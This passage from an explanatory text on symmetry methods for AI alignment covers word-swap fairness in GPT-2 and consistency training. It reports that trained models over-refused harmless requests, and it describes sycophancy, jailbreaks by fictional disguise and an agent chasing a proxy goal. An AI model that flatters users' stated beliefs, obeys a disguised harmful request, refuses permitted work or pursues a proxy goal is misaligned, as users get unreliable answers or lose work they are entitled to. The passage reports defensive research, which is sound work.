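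However, invariance alone is too weak a requirement. A reward that gives every action the same score is invariant under any change of framework, but useless. A model that rates all theft as acceptable, no matter who steals from whom, is consistent when the names change. Some other source of information has to establish which of the consistent judgments are right.

Another objection is that equivariance makes networks more capable. The equivariant robot policies needed about half as many demonstrations as the best ordinary ones, which gives developers a good commercial reason to use symmetry. But if the symmetry doesn't distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, the agent may just get better at pursuing the proxy.

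### Swapping words for demographic groups

Researchers have built language models with a simple symmetry of this kind. Basu, Sattigeri and colleagues (2022), in *Equi-Tuning*, start with lists of matching words, such as "man" and "woman" or "he" and "she". A transformation $g$ swaps the words in each pair and leaves neutral words like "engineer" alone. They call a model fair if, for any opening text $X_1$ and continuation $X_2$,

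$$P(gX_2 \mid gX_1) = P(X_2 \mid X_1).$$

"Dad" must then be as likely after "he is a" as "mom" is after "she is a", provided both pairs are on the list.

The method symmetrizes an existing model by averaging its predictions for the original and swapped texts, with the second set swapped back. Suppose that after "The nurse said that", the original model gives "he" a probability of 0.1 and "she" 0.5. The opening contains no listed words, so swapping doesn't change it. The average gives each pronoun

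$$\frac{0.1 + 0.5}{2} = 0.3.$$

This is the intended result for a nurse, but if the designer forgot to list "father" and "mother", the method would do the same after "My father said that", where the symmetry is incorrect. A relaxed version lets the designer exempt a set of general words, but it no longer guarantees equal probabilities for whole sentences.

Basu and colleagues applied both versions to GPT-2, a small language model with 117 million weights, without further training. They had it continue sentences about men and women, Black and white people, and gay and straight people, with 500 continuations for each group and type of sentence. An automatic classifier rated how favourably each continuation portrayed the group. Both versions reduced the differences in ratings between groups, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before.

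Small differences remained even for the exactly symmetric model. Basu and colleagues traced these to the classifier used to measure them, which sometimes gave different ratings to two sentences that differed only in the words "gay" and "straight".

Equal treatment can also mean treating every group badly. In *Efficient Equivariant Transfer Learning from Pretrained Models*, Basu, Katdare and colleagues found that if the original model wrote negatively about one group, averaging spread some of the negativity to the other. Their alternative, equizero, generates a few words for each swapped version of the text, keeps the version that the classifier rates most favourably and swaps its words back as needed. The result is still symmetric, and the ratings were higher for the groups as a whole. But equizero selects text using the same classifier that then rates it, so the method guarantees some of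 this improvement. The higher ratings don't establish that people would find the text equally improved.

The same methods greatly improved performance on a language task where the symmetry was exactly right: translating commands into actions. The training data included "run twice" but used "jump" only by itself, and the test used longer commands with "jump". An ordinary network scored 0 percent. Symmetrizing it over swaps of "jump" and "run" raised this to 7.1 percent, and equizero reached 75.2 percent. When the researchers also trained the symmetrized network further, it reached 97.9 percent. The designer had to know which two words to swap, but the network learned a rule that its original training had not taught it.

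### Training models to ignore irrelevant cues

Many irrelevant cues can be worded in too many ways to list. A language model may answer a question correctly when asked directly but give a wrong answer if the user says they believe it, a failure known as sycophancy. It may refuse a harmful request but comply when the user disguises it as fiction, which is one form of jailbreak. A program can apply the same calculation to every ordering of a list of options, but it can't recognize every way of expressing an opinion or disguising a request. Developers therefore train models to respond the same way with or without these cues, instead of building in that invariance.

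In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) record a model's answer to a plain prompt, add an irrelevant cue to the prompt, and train the model to give the same answer. This is data augmentation with the model's own answers as labels. On one set of harmful requests, this training reduced the share of successful jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8 to 2.9 percent.

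The model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked harmful. A second version of the method trains the model's internal activations, rather than its answers, to match. This version caused fewer of these refusals but stopped far fewer jailbreaks.

| Method | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Matching activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Matching answers | 5.7% | 75.5% |

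The figures are averages over two tests of each kind, so the first column differs from the 2.9 percent above. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding ordinary examples of harmless requests to the training data would reduce the unnecessary refusals, but they did not test this.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that recorded answers teach the model to memorize surface details. In their method, the model being trained reads the prompt with the cue and writes its own answer. A frozen copy of the original model reads the plain prompt and calculates how likely it would have been to write each word. For a word $y_t$ that follows the words $y_{<t}$, the training signal is

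$$\delta_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \text{cue}) - \log \pi_0(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \text{plain}),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ the frozen copy. If a user's suggestion raises the probability of answering "C" from 0.1 to 0.6, $\delta_t$ is $\log 6$, or about 1.8, and training makes that answer less likely.

The test used three models and 6,000 pairs of multiple-choice questions, with one version in each pair suggesting a wrong answer. The original models chose the suggested answer 15.4 percent of the time on average. Training on recorded answers lowered this to 11.2 percent, and the new method lowered it to 8.1 percent. The new method also did less damage to the models' other abilities. The suggestion still changed some answers, but all three models gave the same answer with and without it in more than 88 percent of cases. Some of the remaining changes may be due to chance,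 because the models' outputs are partly random.

Consistency training can remove a proxy only if the model already behaves well without the cue. Han and colleagues point out that their training signal gets worse if no version of the prompt leads the frozen copy to behave correctly. Irpan and colleagues warn that the method can make a model consistently unsafe, and they avoided this by keeping only examples where the model had refused the plain request. For an agent with the wrong goal, there may be no examples of correct behaviour. If the corridor agent already walks to the lamp, training it to act consistently across wall colours will only make it walk to the lamp whatever colour the walls are.
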